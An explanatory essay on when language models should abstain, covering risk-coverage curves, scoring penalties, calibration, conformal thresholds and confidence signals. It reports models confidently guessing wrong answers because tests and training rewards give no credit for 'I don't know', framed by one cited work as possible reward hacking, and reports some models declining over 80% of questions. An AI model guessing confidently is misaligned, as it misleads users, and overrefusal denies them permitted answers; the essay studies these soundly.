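# Selective answering with language models: does more test-time compute improve the decision to abstain?

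## Selective answering and test-time compute

A language model answers selectively when it uses a rule to decide which questions to answer and which to decline. It can decline by writing "I don't know", but models often give an answer where a careful person would admit ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example from May 2025. They asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond with a date only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

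A correct date would have saved the user a search, and after "I don't know" the user would have had to do little more than that search. A wrong date is usually worse than "I don't know", because the user can't tell from "15-06" that it is a guess. How much worse depends on how the date is used. A wrong date of birth on a medical record matters more than a birthday card sent in the wrong month.

*Is That Your Final Answer?* (Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme, 2025) scores a correct answer at one point and an abstention (any response that withholds a definite answer) at zero. A wrong answer loses nothing under what the paper calls Exam Odds, one point under Jeopardy Odds and twenty points under High-Stakes Odds. Under Exam Odds, answering beats abstaining whenever the model has some chance of being right. If that chance is p, the expected score for answering under Jeopardy Odds is p − (1 − p), which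 is positive when p exceeds one half. Under High-Stakes Odds it is p − 20(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds 20/21, or about 95%.

Most published tests of language models in effect use Exam Odds. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Tuning a model to do well on such tests rewards it for guessing. Kalai and colleagues think this explains much of why confident guessing survives the later stages of training, which developers use partly to get rid of it.

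Users may not make up for a model that never abstains, though in principle they could do so by doubting what it says. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested something close to this in five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered questions about small visual details in films. Some had access to AI advice that was wrong by design. In the first experiment, the share of "I don't know" responses was 36% without the advice and 6% with it. In a replication, it was 44% without and 3% with. Paying people for accuracy reversed only a little of this drop. The experiments don't show what happens when the advice is usually right.

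### A model and a rule

The idea of a machine that can decline to answer is decades older than language models. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write such a system as a pair (f, g). The model f proposes an answer f(x) to every input x. Under the rule g, the system returns f(x) when g(x) = 1 and "don't know" when g(x) = 0.

The usual way to build g is to attach a score κ(x) to each proposed answer and release the answer only if κ(x) is at least some threshold θ. The score is a confidence signal, meant to rise with the chance that the answer is correct. Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that it tends to rank right answers above wrong ones, so it need not be a probability. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers. If the score ranks well, raising the threshold also increases selective accuracy, the share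 of released answers that are right.

Their f was an already trained image classifier, which they kept fixed while they looked for a good g. It is harder to treat f as fixed with a language model, because letting the model work longer on a question can change both the answer it proposes and the confidence attached to that answer. Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from f and g changing together.

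### Reasons to abstain

In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) sort the reasons for declining to answer by whether they concern the question, the model or human values. Refusals for safety or privacy belong to the last group and raise separate problems, since a harmful answer is still unacceptable when it is correct. The reasons that concern the model need to be divided further, because a model can fail when it lacks a fact or when it lacks the ability to work out the answer.

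The birthday is a missing fact. Nobody can infer it from a person's name or from other people's birthdays, so a model either learned it in training or did not. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary and prove a lower limit on the errors these facts cause in a model that has just finished pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to imitate a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training data, and it does not apply to a model that always writes "I don't know".

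Their other example needs no outside knowledge. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The correct answer is 1. The model fails partly because language models process text in tokens, word pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. But an encrypted message may have exactly one correct decryption that no feasible amount of computation will find, and in that case any model should answer "I don't know".

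Other questions have no definite answer as asked. If a question asks how long a 300-litre tank takes to fill but doesn't give the flow rate, even a system with perfect memory and arithmetic should decline to answer or ask for the rate. Wen and colleagues also put ambiguous questions in this category, along with questions about things nobody could know.

Extra computation might affect these cases quite differently. On the letter count, it can turn a wrong answer into a right one, which removes the reason to abstain. It cannot supply a birthday the model never learned. It might help the model recall a half-learned birthday or recognize that it has no basis for any of the candidate dates, but it might equally make the model more committed to one of them. With longer reasoning about the tank, the model could notice that the flow rate is missing, or it could invent one and calculate a neat answer.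 An experiment using only mathematics problems is therefore weak evidence about birthdays. Many real questions also combine these cases because they require recalling a fact and then calculating with it.

### Longer reasoning and repeated sampling

Test-time compute is the computation a system uses to answer a question after training. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) divide the methods into sequential ones, where later steps build on earlier steps, and parallel ones, where the computations run independently. In practice, the choice is mostly between letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning and repeated sampling, which means asking the same question many times with some randomness and taking the most common answer.

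A long chain of reasoning ends in one answer, so the confidence signal has to come from somewhere else. Repeated sampling provides its own signal, agreement, which is the share of samples that give the most common answer. The three birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 all differed, so a system that compared them would have had good reason to withhold all three. But samples can also agree on a wrong answer. The ten trials of counting Ds returned only 2s and 3s, so at least five must have given the same wrong number.

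OpenAI's developer documentation describes reasoning models as models that generate reasoning tokens before they respond, from a few hundred to tens of thousands depending on the problem. The user pays for these tokens but does not see them. Developers can influence how many are generated through an effort setting, which ranges from "none" to "max". Models need not support every value, and the current GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, does not support "none".

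An effort setting controls a model's reasoning only loosely. Anthropic's *Effort*, a documentation page for Claude, calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still reasons at length about a hard problem, but less than it would at high effort. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 does not accept a reasoning budget in tokens. Google let developers set such a budget for its Gemini 2.5 models, but warned that a model might overshoot or undershoot it. From Gemini 3 onwards, Google recommends coarser "thinking levels" instead. Developers can also cap total output, but a model that reaches the cap while still reasoning may return no answer.

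Experiments that compare low with high effort vary the effort requested, but the model's reasoning length still varies from question to question. Hard questions tend to draw longer reasoning, so even if long chains are associated with wrong answers, their length may not be the cause.

Budget forcing avoids this by controlling the length of the reasoning from outside the model. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced it for s1-32B, a model they made by further training an existing one on 1,000 worked problems. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer based on its reasoning so far. To lengthen the reasoning, the software blocks that marker when the model is about to produce it and adds the word "Wait" so that the model continues. In their example, s1-32B counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After "Wait" is added, it rechecks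 the word and counts three.

On 30 competition mathematics problems, the method raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 57%, or two more problems solved. The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and Muennighoff and colleagues note that too many "Wait"s can send the model into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) argues that most, perhaps all, of the improvement seen with larger forced budgets comes from cutting the model's reasoning short at smaller ones, and hardly any from adding "Wait". If so, accuracy may rise with the budget mainly because interrupting the model early hurts it, rather than because thinking longer than usual helps. A graph of accuracy against tokens can look the same in both cases.

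### An outside rule or the model's own choice

The studies differ in what makes the decision to abstain. Jurayj and colleagues use a rule outside the model. They force two open models, one of them s1-32B, to reason for a fixed number of tokens on the same 30 mathematics problems. They then add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer, which measures how likely the model is to give that answer rather than another, and withhold the answer if the sum falls below a threshold. The model always proposes an answer, and the rule alone determines whether the user sees it.

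Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, let the model decide whether to answer. They prompt it to answer "only when you are sure of it" and otherwise to say "I don't know". They put factual questions to 14 reasoning models without web access and vary the length of reasoning through effort settings, token budgets or budget forcing, depending on what each model allows. Another model marks every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

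With an outside rule, the threshold is a number that the operator can see. The operator can use one set of scored answers to work out the results at every other threshold, and can keep the threshold fixed as the reasoning grows longer. Coverage can still change, because more answers will pass if longer reasoning raises the scores of right and wrong answers alike. When the model decides, the threshold depends on how the model responds to the word "sure", and the operator can't see it. It can shift with the wording of the prompt or, possibly, with the length of the reasoning. Under this same prompt, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of the questions, and Zhao and colleagues dropped the instruction for those two models.

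Some arrangements fall in between. Kalai and colleagues propose writing the threshold into the question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident because a mistake loses nine points. The model still decides whether to answer, but it has a stated threshold to apply. The decision can also come before the final answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attach a small predictor to the model's internal states. The predictor estimates the chance of eventual success as the model reasons, and the model stops as soon as the estimate drops too low.

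Jurayj and colleagues use an outside rule to decide when a model abstains on mathematics questions, where the likely reason to abstain is failed reasoning. Zhao and colleagues let the model decide for itself on factual questions, where the reason is more often a missing fact. If their conclusions differ, either the way abstention is decided or the type of question could be responsible.

Whether longer reasoning improves a model's results also depends on how wrong answers are scored. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions after brief reasoning and gets 45 right, and after long reasoning it answers 80 and gets 56 right. That is eleven more correct answers and nine more wrong ones, which is better under Exam Odds, better by two points under Jeopardy Odds, and far worse under High-Stakes Odds. These totals also don't show why the results changed. The longer reasoning may have let the model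 solve problems it couldn't solve before, made its right answers easier to tell from wrong ones, or only made it more likely to answer. Only the second of these improves the decision to abstain, so whether more test-time compute improves that decision is a separate question from whether it makes models more accurate.

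## How coverage trades against accuracy

A selective accuracy of 99% means little without the coverage, because a system that answers only the easiest questions will rarely be wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv define coverage and selective risk for questions drawn at random from some population. Coverage is φ = E[g(x)], the probability that the rule g releases an answer. Selective risk is R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ, where f(x) is the system's answer, y is the true answer, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. On a finite test, selective risk is one minus selective accuracy.

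### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose a model proposes answers to five questions with confidence 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the answers at 0.8 and 0.3 are wrong. With a threshold of 0.9, the system answers two questions and gets both right. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 adds a wrong answer, so the risk rises to 1/3 at 60% coverage. At 0.6 the risk falls to 1/4, and it rises to 2/5 when the system answers every question.

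Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Its right-hand end is the model's ordinary error rate, because at full coverage the threshold excludes nothing. With a perfect confidence signal, the curve would stay at zero until all the correct answers were included, then rise. With a useless signal, it would be roughly flat, since the released answers would be a random sample of all answers.

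The area under the risk-coverage curve summarizes the curve in one number, and a smaller area is better. In the example, the area is the average of the five risks, about 0.20. A perfect ranking of the same answers would give 0.13, and a random one about 0.40. Even the perfect ranking doesn't reach zero because two of the five answers are wrong, so the area depends on the model's accuracy as well as its confidence signal.

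*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) plots accuracy instead of risk against coverage, so a larger area under the curve is better. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, the area was 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.43 for its thinking version. The thinking version may have solved more questions or ranked its answers better by confidence, and comparing the two models' areas doesn't show which.

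Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence signals for choosing which images the same classifier should answer. At 60% coverage, the error was 10% when they used the network's highest class score, and more than 20% when they used how much the output varied as random parts of the network were switched off. Only the signal changed, so the gap came from how each signal ranked the images.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) plots risk against coverage for six language models on scientific claims and biomedical questions. The models differed only modestly in accuracy, while withholding the least confident answers cut the risk substantially at moderate coverage. The confidence scores for all six came from the same separate model, which checked claims against evidence. This may partly explain why the pattern was so stable across them.

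### The best threshold

A curve shows the available trade-offs, but choosing a point on it requires setting a penalty for wrong answers. The break-even points for Jeopardy Odds and High-Stakes Odds come from the same formula. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − c(1 − p), which is positive exactly when p > c/(1 + c). The best threshold is 0.5 at c = 1, 0.75 at c = 3 and about 0.952 at c = 20. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), an evaluation of products that look up documents before they answer, sets c = 4, which gives a threshold of 0.8.

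An operator can set a threshold t by deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, or by awarding t points for abstaining and deducting nothing for mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the two schemes are equivalent, because subtracting t from every score in the second and dividing by 1 − t gives the first.

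C. K. Chow derived a rule of this kind in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and in 1970 analysed how errors trade against rejections. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) focused on the curve and on how much coverage a system can keep at a given risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer this view because costs are often hard to state, such as the cost of an autopilot handing control back to the driver. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) applied selective prediction to question answering and tested it on questions partly from sources unlike the training data. The model's own probabilities were a poor guide to when to abstain, because it was overconfident on unfamiliar questions.

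Chow's rule applies to each answer separately. Lowering the threshold lets the model give more answers, and this is worthwhile whenever the accuracy of the added answers exceeds c/(1 + c), even if they lower the average accuracy.

### Two budgets on 100 questions

Suppose that with a small reasoning budget a model answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 19 right. With a large budget it answers 50 and gets 44 right. The last row of the table shows the result of raising the threshold so that the model gives only its 20 most confident large-budget answers, assuming all 20 are correct.

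| | Answered | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 5 | Score at c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 20 | 19 | 1 | 95% | 18 | 14 | −1 |
| Large budget | 50 | 44 | 6 | 88% | 38 | 14 | −76 |
| Large budget, higher threshold | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The large budget lowers selective accuracy by seven percentage points compared with the small one but, at c = 1, more than doubles the score. It adds 25 right answers and 5 wrong ones. These additional answers are 83% accurate, so they raise the score as long as the penalty for a mistake is less than five points. At c = 20, both budgets score lower than a system that never answers. The small budget does so only narrowly, because its accuracy of 19 out of 20 is slightly below the 20 out of 21 needed to match that system.

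Much of the −76 score may be due to the threshold rather than to longer reasoning. Releasing 50 answers at 88% accuracy makes sense when each mistake loses one point, but is reckless when each loses twenty. If the 20 most confident answers are all right, a higher threshold that releases only those raises the score to 20. If only 17 of them are right, the score at the same coverage is −43, and longer reasoning has made the most confident answers less reliable. The totals of 44 right and 6 wrong are compatible with either case.

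A fair comparison either resets the abstention threshold for each compute budget or compares budgets at equal coverage. The threshold has to be set on separate questions, because one chosen on the test questions will partly fit chance features of those questions. Comparing at equal coverage doesn't require setting a penalty for wrong answers, but a comparison at 20% coverage leaves out other questions that the larger budget might answer at an acceptable risk. The full curve of accuracy against coverage for each budget is more informative than either comparison.

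### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

The threshold c/(1 + c) applies to the true chance of being right, which a confidence signal may not match. Calibration error measures the mismatch. The usual method groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets seven right, the gap is 20 points. If it gives ten more at 60% and gets six right, the gap is zero. The calibration error is then 10 points, or 0.10.

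The best-threshold formula can fail when a model is overconfident. Wang and colleagues asked ten models to state their confidence in their answers to Humanity's Last Exam, and released an answer only when that confidence reached c/(1 + c). When the penalty c was ten points or more, every model scored higher under this rule than when it decided for itself whether to answer. Yet all ten still scored below zero, so never answering would have been better. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, reported 85% confidence on average and had a calibration error of 0.74.

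A confidence signal can be well calibrated and still not be useful for selection. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has no calibration error, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In a more extreme example from Kalai and colleagues, a model that is always wrong and always assigns 0% confidence also has no calibration error.

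The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a right answer contributes 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. If the true chance of a right answer is p and the model reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is smallest at q = p, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the expected score.

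Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that scores like the Brier score are mixtures of scores at single abstention thresholds. Suppose again that abstaining earns t points and a wrong answer earns nothing. Releasing a wrong answer then loses t compared with abstaining, and withholding a right one loses 1 − t compared with answering. Averaging this loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives the Brier score. The Brier score is a reasonable summary for an operator who doesn't know how harmful mistakes will be, but a poor guide for one who knows that c = 20, because thresholds above 0.95 make up only about a twentieth of the average.

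AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Of the five answers plotted earlier, three are right and two are wrong, which makes six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in every pair except the one where it has 0.6 and the wrong answer has 0.8, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every confidence value would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged.

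### Separating the effects of extra compute

Extra compute can have several effects, which look different on the risk-coverage curve. If the system gets more answers right, the curve is lower at its right-hand end, where every question is answered. If the system gets better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones, the curve is lower at partial coverage. If only its willingness to answer changes, the system moves to a different point on the same curve.

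Accuracy at full coverage shows whether the model gets more answers right. Measuring it requires an answer to every question, including those the system would decline. These answers are easy to get when a separate rule decides whether to abstain, because the model always proposes an answer. When the model itself decides, the experimenter has to ask again and require an answer, as Moon does. Without those answers, a model that only abstains less often can be mistaken for one that has become better at solving problems.

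Coverage at a fixed threshold, or under a fixed instruction, measures how willing a model is to answer. If longer reasoning adds five points to every confidence value, more answers pass the threshold, but accuracy and AUROC stay the same. Calibration error also changes, and whether it improves depends on whether the model was underconfident or overconfident. A lower calibration error therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

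AUROC, the natural measure of discrimination, can mislead when the answers change. In the five-question example, suppose extra reasoning corrects the answer at 0.3 and raises its confidence to 0.7. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, and risk is no higher at any coverage. Yet AUROC drops from 0.83 to 0.5, because the correction removed the error that was easy to spot and left the confident one at 0.8. On the four questions whose answers did not change, AUROC is 0.67 before and after.

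Moon encountered a related problem when comparing models' decisions with their self-assessments, because answers sometimes changed between prompts. The results depended on how the analysis treated those changes, and one check used only unchanged answers. Excluding changed answers isolates the confidence signal, but it removes the questions that extra compute affected most, so an experiment on reasoning budgets also needs the full accuracy-coverage curve.

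When the model itself decides whether to answer, there may be no confidence values to rank. Moon therefore compares the model's decisions with those based on a confidence signal at the same coverage. If the model declines 30 questions, the analysis also selects the 30 with the lowest values of the signal, then counts how many correct answers each method discards. If the model discards more, it is worse than the signal at choosing which questions to decline, regardless of its overall willingness to answer.

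### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

An operator may want to limit risk, for example to at most 5% wrong among the released answers. The simple approach is to pick the lowest threshold that meets this limit on questions with known answers. But a threshold can meet the limit on those questions by luck, so Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk, adds a margin for chance.

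The operator chooses a target risk and a small probability δ of missing it. The method sorts the labelled examples by confidence and tries a threshold. If n answers pass and k of them are wrong, it computes an upper bound b on the true risk by solving

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, with the sum running from j = 0 to k.

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer mistakes in n answers when the true error rate is b, so the bound is the error rate at which a result this good would have probability only δ. If b is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold to gain coverage; otherwise, it tries a higher one. It halves the remaining range each time. Because each extra attempt is another chance to get a good result by luck, the method divides δ by the number of attempts.

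On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled images, a target risk of 1% and δ = 0.001. The classifier then gave an answer for 79% of the test images, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong.

The bound uses only the examples that pass the threshold, so it weakens at low coverage. High-stakes use calls for strict thresholds, which leave the fewest examples. With δ = 5% and a threshold fixed in advance, the upper bound on risk is about 22% when 19 of 20 answers are right, and about 14% when all 20 are. Certifying the accuracy of 20/21 required at c = 20 would take at least 62 released answers without a mistake, or about 310 labelled questions at 20% coverage.

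*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that set thresholds from a calibration set without assuming any particular distribution of the data. The method uses the same binomial bound and picks the lowest confidence threshold whose bound stays within the error budget. It assumes that calibration questions and later questions are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order.

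The guarantee applies to the average error rate over all released answers. Suppose half the released answers are to easy questions, with a 2% error rate, and half are to hard ones, with an 18% error rate, so the overall rate is 10%. If hard questions later make up 80% of the released answers, the overall rate rises to nearly 15%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. Salem and colleagues simulated such shifts on multiple-choice tests, and the standard method exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials.

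Salem and colleagues propose separate thresholds for groups of questions. On one of their two tests, this removed the violations for two of three small models but lowered coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. Splitting the questions into groups also brings back the shortage of examples, since each threshold has only its own group's examples to draw on. With an error budget of 10% and δ = 5%, a group needs at least 29 released answers, all correct, before any threshold can pass. They leave out groups with fewer than 30 examples.

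Moon found a similar weakness when the dataset changed. The model was asked about its own answer, and the probability it gave to "correct" was adjusted using questions with known answers. When the adjustment used one set of trivia questions and the test used another, applying a threshold of 0.75 to this probability outside the model did worse than a prompt that offered the reply "I abstain".

Changing the reasoning budget can also break the guarantee, because the evidence gathered at the old budget no longer describes the system. The operator has to rerun the calibration questions at each budget.

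### Tests that reward guessing

A test that gives no credit for abstaining in effect sets c = 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes, because some definite answer always has a positive chance of being right. The same holds for a model that can search the web when the search leaves it unsure.

In the 2026 version of the argument, Kalai and colleagues compare OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Each declined the rest. If a right answer earns one point, GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.08 points. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's original lead in accuracy came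 from answering more questions, not from knowing more.

Compute spent on deciding when to abstain can also appear to make a model worse if accuracy is the only measure. In another experiment, each of four frontier models answered every question twice, and the system abstained if that model judged its two answers inconsistent. With this check, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its average score at c = 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

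Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. When they did this, the conflict disappeared, and the extra compute raised the scores of all four models at every penalty they tried. When wrong answers carried no penalty, the models used the extra compute to pick the better of two answers.

Training can also reward guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gives zero reward to any response without a matching number. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report that such right-or-wrong rewards often worsen calibration, and they add a Brier score to the reward to correct this. This evidence supports the claim that incentives matter, but it bears more directly on training rewards than on leaderboards.

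It is less clear how much of the problem comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and a reward for not abstaining, but don't separate them by experiment. Their proof shows that guessing is the best strategy on most current tests, but not how many wrong answers would disappear if the tests changed.

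Stating the rule in the prompt may also help today's models only a little. Wang and colleagues stated penalties of 0.1 to 100 points in the prompt, and the models abstained barely more often as the penalty rose. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more at higher thresholds. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they were still answering too often.

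Moon's experiment shows that a rise in abstention can be misleading, because models may abstain more often without taking into account the penalty for a mistake. The experiment tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it decreased it by less than one percentage point.

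Training might fix this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that models can learn to follow stated thresholds, and attributes earlier failures to lost training signals and an unstable reward scale. Moon's attempt with one 7-billion-parameter model was less successful. After training at two thresholds, the model did not consistently follow new ones. After training at four, it answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test that Moon had set in advance, mainly because its decisions often departed from the rule it was trained on.

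## Confidence signals from a single answer

A rule outside the model can sort answers only if each one has a confidence value. When the model answers a question just once, that value can come from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the model's reply when asked whether the answer is true, a percentage the model writes, or its internal activations. Measuring agreement across samples takes more compute because the model has to answer several times.

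Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), in which Anthropic researchers tested the company's own models, with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the letters were well calibrated. It was harder to get equally good confidence values for answers the models had written themselves.

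### The probability of the answer's tokens

A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole answer. Software usually adds their logarithms instead, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small to store accurately.

Suppose a model writes the birthday "15-06" as three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.98 and 0.4. Their natural logarithms are −0.693, −0.020 and −0.916, which add up to −1.629. Exponentiating the sum gives e^(−1.629), or about 0.20, so the model had about a 20% chance of writing exactly this string.

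Each extra token lowers the sum, so long answers tend to score worse than short ones. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for length, and here gives −0.543 per token, or 0.58. But an average can hide one doubtful token among many predictable ones, such as the month in a date. Another option is to use the lowest token probability, which is 0.4 here. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared several scores of this kind in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* and found that the lowest value worked best.

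The choice of which tokens to score also matters. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. For one 7-billion-parameter model answering trivia questions, Orgad and colleagues raised the AUROC of the lowest-probability score from 0.63 to 0.75 by using only the answer tokens.

The model computes these probabilities anyway, so using them as a confidence signal takes almost no extra compute. But the operator needs access to them, and *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers of commercial models often withhold them.

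A more basic problem is that one answer can have many wordings. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Suppose a model gives the first wording a probability of 0.45, the second 0.15, and plain "George Washington" 0.35. The correct person then has a total probability of 0.95, but no single wording scores above 0.45. On a question with only one natural wording, the same model might give its answer 0.6 and other candidates 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would withhold the first answer and release the second, even though the first has the higher total probability. Lettered options avoid this problem because each answer is a single token, and whole-number answers to mathematics problems largely avoid it too.

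When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning usually contains the final answer already, so the answer's token probabilities partly measure how reliably the model copies its own conclusion. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tested the average token probability on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the AUROC was 0.72, but the calibration error was 0.36 because confidence was far too high. On mathematics, the AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance. Jurayj and colleagues use a similar score on mathematics, though with other models and a sum instead of an average.

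Training after pretraining can also distort the probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models became badly overconfident after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards responses that people prefer. They largely corrected this by raising the temperature to 2.5, which means dividing the model's raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities. In a choice between two options, this turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86. It corrects the calibration of such answers but doesn't change their ranking, so the AUROC stays the same.

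### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues dealt with the wording problem by asking the model a second question. The model first writes an answer. A new prompt then shows it the original question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. This verdict is a single token, even when the answer itself, such as "George Washington", can be written in many ways. The confidence signal, which they call P(True), is the probability the model gives to "(A)".

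The method needs one more short pass through the model and access to the token probabilities of the reply. When some probability falls on other tokens, the software ignores it and divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has 0.60 and "False" has 0.20, the signal is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75.

Answers with a P(True) above one half were much more likely to be right than answers in general, and the gap widened with model size. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed close to 50%. Adding 20 examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Kadavath and colleagues also found that models were worse at judging their own answers than at judging answer options written by people. This is plausible because a model tends to write answers to which it already assigns a high probability.

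A second pass is worth running only if it gives a better confidence signal than the token probabilities, which require no extra compute. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares the two using five small open models on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (hard school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Each model scored every option by its average log-probability per token and chose the one with the highest score. The same model then judged, in response to a second prompt, whether that choice was correct. The table gives the results for Qwen-7B, the model that gained the most.

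| Test | Signal | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average log-probability | 0.369 | 0.362 | 1% |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-verification | 0.271 | 0.121 | 46% |
| ARC-Challenge | Summed log-probability | 0.235 | 0.148 | 33% |
| TruthfulQA | Average log-probability | 0.444 | 0.392 | 0.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Self-verification | 0.395 | 0.351 | 0.3% |
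| TruthfulQA | Summed log-probability | 0.375 | 0.257 | 12% |

On ARC-Challenge, self-verification did far better than the average log-probability, but the average was a weak baseline, with an AUROC of only 0.56. The summed log-probability, which needs no second pass, had a lower error than self-verification at 80% coverage. Self-verification did better at the stricter thresholds that an operator worried about mistakes would use.

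The summed score also determines which answer is given, and that answer may differ from the option with the best average. Its low error at 80% coverage may therefore come from better answers rather than better ranking. Its lower AUROC (0.75, against 0.89 for self-verification) suggests this, though each AUROC was measured on that method's own set of answers.

On TruthfulQA, self-verification helped Qwen-7B only a little and made some models worse. AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.36 for TinyLlama-1.1B, so a wrong answer usually received more confidence than a right one. It fell from 0.61 to 0.49 for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The prompt's wording also mattered, as Qwen-1.5B scored 0.62 when the prompt presented the task as an audit and 0.55 with the standard prompt.

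Phalod suggests that a model may detect a weak inference yet fail to detect that a fluent answer is false, but the two tests differ in too many ways to confirm this. The models also chose among fixed options without writing any reasoning. In that format, the DeepSeek model, which is built to reason before answering, got 28% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, close to chance for four options. Its poor self-verification is therefore weak evidence about reasoning models in normal use.

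### Confidence in words or per cent

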